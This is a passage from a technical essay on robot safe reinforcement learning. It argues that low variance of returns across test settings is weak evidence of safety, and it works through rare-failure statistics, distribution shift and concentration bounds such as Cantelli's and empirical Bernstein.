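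So return and safety violations are only sometimes related. They are most likely to be related when the same event lowers the return and causes a violation, as when the race car overshoots. The four-legged robot, however, could apparently earn a similar reward whether or not it stayed within the safety budget.

These studies compare training methods, mostly using averages. A more direct test of the argument would be to measure how much each policy's return varies between settings, across many policies, and then check whether the policies that vary less also break fewer limits.

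### Failures too rare to add any spread

A policy that drops its load on average once in 200 episodes, whatever the setting, would do so two or three times a day if it ran 500 episodes daily. If a team tests it for 20 episodes in each of five settings, there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that all 100 episodes succeed. The team would then record a 100% success rate in every setting and zero variance across settings, the same result as for a policy that never fails.

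The test has a 30% chance of including exactly one failure. The success rates are then 100% in four settings and 95% in the fifth, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The team might suspect a problem with the fifth setting, though the policy is equally reliable in all five. The measured spread depends on whether the rare failure occurs during the test.

The number of episodes is a better basis for bounding the failure rate. After 100 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 3.0%, well above this policy's actual rate of 0.5%. The zero spread across settings is no reason to lower that bound, because with no failures the observed rate is zero in every setting.

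### Steady over the wrong range

Low variance across settings shows that a policy performed similarly in the settings tested. If the test used five settings drawn at random from the conditions of use, a sixth drawn the same way has a one in six chance of being worse than all of them (ignoring ties), because each of the six is equally likely to be the worst. This chance is the same whether the variance is low or high. Low variance does make it more plausible that, if the sixth setting is worse, it will be only slightly worse.

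Teams rarely choose test settings at random, and a policy can be insensitive to one kind of change but not another. Li and colleagues' 13 perturbations changed the success rate of π0.5 by only 2 percentage points on average. But when they placed extra objects in the robot's path, the success rate fell from 70% to 61%, and the share of episodes with unsafe contact rose from 12% to 32%.

Most of this harm appeared with the first six extra objects. Between six and fifteen, success stayed within a narrow range and unsafe contact rose only slightly. A team that tested only cluttered scenes would have seen steady results and would not have discovered how strongly clutter affected the policy.

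Queeney and colleagues give a similar example from training. Standard safe reinforcement learning stayed within its safety budget for 97% of training time, but only 51% of the finished policies did so after the physics changed. Training with a variety of physics raised this to 76% when it varied the same property as the test, but only to 55% when it varied a different one. For example, varying the ground friction helped the walking robots little when the test changed the torso.

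The problem also occurs outside robotics. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated diabetes treatment task. Policies that met their safety constraints during training often broke them with new patients.

Even a second robot of the same design can be a new setting, as in *Physical Atari*, and so can an unfamiliar towel, as in *RL-100*.

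### What a small standard deviation guarantees

Low variance can support a guarantee if the team measures something directly related to harm, such as peak force. *Cantelli's inequality* limits how often a quantity can lie far above its average, whatever the shape of its distribution. If the standard deviation is σ and the safety limit is a distance *d* above the mean, then

chance of reaching the limit ≤ σ²/(σ² + *d*²).

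Suppose the peak force in a run averages 60 newtons with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 140. Then *d*, the gap between the average and the limit, is 80, and the chance of reaching the limit is at most 100/6,500, or about 1.5%. To get the same bound by counting violations, the team would need 194 runs with none.

An engineer who assumes a bell curve might expect a much lower figure, since 140 newtons is eight standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how much the shape of the distribution matters when the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

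| Distribution of peak force | Chance of reaching 140 N |
|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | about 6 in 10¹⁶ |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | about 6 in a million |
| Student's *t*, three degrees of freedom (heavier tails still) | about 4 in 10,000 |
| Worst case under Cantelli's inequality | 1 in 65 |

In the worst case, 64 runs out of 65 peak at 58.75 newtons and the other one reaches 140. A robot could produce something close to this if it normally touches an object gently but occasionally gets stuck against the edge of a table. Fifty runs can't rule out this pattern, because there is a 46% chance that none of them reaches 140 newtons. The measured standard deviation is then zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of reaching the limit, when the true chance is 1.5%.

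The inequality requires the true mean and standard deviation, and a short test provides only estimates of them. The standard deviation must also be taken over individual runs, not over the averages for each setting. If those averages of peak force differ by 1 newton, using that figure as the standard deviation gives a bound of 0.016%. This is about a hundred times too low if the standard deviation over individual runs is 10 newtons.

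The *empirical Bernstein bound* avoids the need to know the true variance. For independent scores between 0 and 1, it gives a margin that the team can add to the observed average to get an upper bound on the true average. At 95% confidence, the margin is

√(2*V* ln 40/*n*) + 7 ln 40/(3(*n* − 1)),

where *V* is the observed variance and *n* is the number of episodes. The first term shrinks to zero when the scores don't vary. The second term remains, because a harmful outcome may exist that the test hasn't yet produced.

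The table compares this margin, in the best case of zero observed variance, with the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores variance. The last column gives the exact bound for a clean record, which the team can use when a score of 0 means no harm and every episode scores 0.

| Episodes | Empirical Bernstein, zero variance | Hoeffding | Exact bound, every score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.058 |
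| 500 | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 0.0017 | 0.017 | 0.0006 |

Even if scores are perfectly steady, a guarantee that uses the variance is no tighter at 50 episodes than one that ignores it. With such scores, it becomes tighter at 52 episodes and is three times tighter at 500, a number that is feasible in simulation but rare on hardware. If the robot's motors limit the force to 200 newtons, the margin on the average peak force is about 35 newtons at 50 episodes (0.18 of the limit) and about 3.5 newtons at 500 (0.017).

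To draw conclusions about new settings, a team has to count each setting's average as one score. If five settings all have the same average, the empirical Bernstein margin is still 2.15. Scores only run from 0 to 1, so a margin that wide guarantees nothing about the average over all settings.

### What steady results are good for

High variance across settings is a valid warning. If a policy succeeds every time in four settings but in only 40% of runs in the fifth, the team should find out why before deployment. The cause may be harmless. In the pushing task, for instance, a puck that starts far from its target takes longer to arrive and earns a lower return.

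Unreliable behaviour and harm also have some causes in common. Huang and colleagues found more violations per occasion in failed runs. In Li and colleagues' tests, longer tasks led to more unsafe contact, and nearly all of the increase came from failed episodes. Higham and colleagues found that the more a perturbation reduced success, the more it tended to increase jerk in the runs that still succeeded (a moderate correlation of 0.43). A policy that rarely fails in any setting avoids at least the harm that comes with failure.

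Steady results are some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how often unsafe policies also give steady results. Suppose 90% of safe policies look steady in a test. Suppose also that half of unsafe policies are erratic, and 20% of those look steady, while the other half do harm at a constant rate or very rarely, and 90% of those look steady. Steady results are then 1.6 times as likely from a safe policy as from an unsafe one, which would raise a team's estimate that the policy is safe from 50% to 62%. Direct evidence can be far stronger. For example, fifty runs without a violation are 117 times as likely from a policy with a 1% violation rate as from one with a 10% rate.

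Variance is more useful when it supplements a measure of harm. As and colleagues do this during training. At each step, their method runs several simulated versions of the robot with different physics and measures how much their predictions of the next state disagree. It then trains the policy on

penalised cost = safety cost + λ × disagreement,

where λ sets how cautious the policy should be. The policy learns to avoid actions whose outcome depends heavily on uncertain physics, such as movements that might make the robot stumble. In three simulated tasks, using at least eight versions was enough to keep the cost within budget. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the extra cost that errors in the simulator could cause. Without the separate safety cost, an action that reliably causes damage would carry no penalty.

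Flageat and colleagues want evaluations to report the spread of returns, but they don't claim that consistency proves safety. They also point out that spread sometimes reflects the test more than the policy. If a faulty sensor adds the same random noise to every reward, all policies have an equally wide spread, and a better sensor would make all of them look steadier.

Low variance also makes predictions more precise. If average peak force varies across five randomly chosen settings with a standard deviation of 2 newtons, a 95% prediction interval for the next setting extends about 6 newtons either side of the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 newtons, it extends about 30. Both figures assume that the setting averages are normally distributed and that the new setting is of the same kind as the others.

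Finally, steady behaviour makes faults easier to detect. If a worn gripper raises the average peak force by 10 newtons, a team needs about 16 runs before the wear and 16 after to notice the change when the standard deviation is 10 newtons, and about 63 before and 63 after when it is 20. Steady behaviour also lets the team set the automatic stop at a lower force. If a policy's peak forces follow a bell curve with an average of 60 newtons and a standard deviation of 3, a stop at 80 newtons will almost never interrupt a normal run. With a standard deviation of 20, the same stop would interrupt about one run in six.
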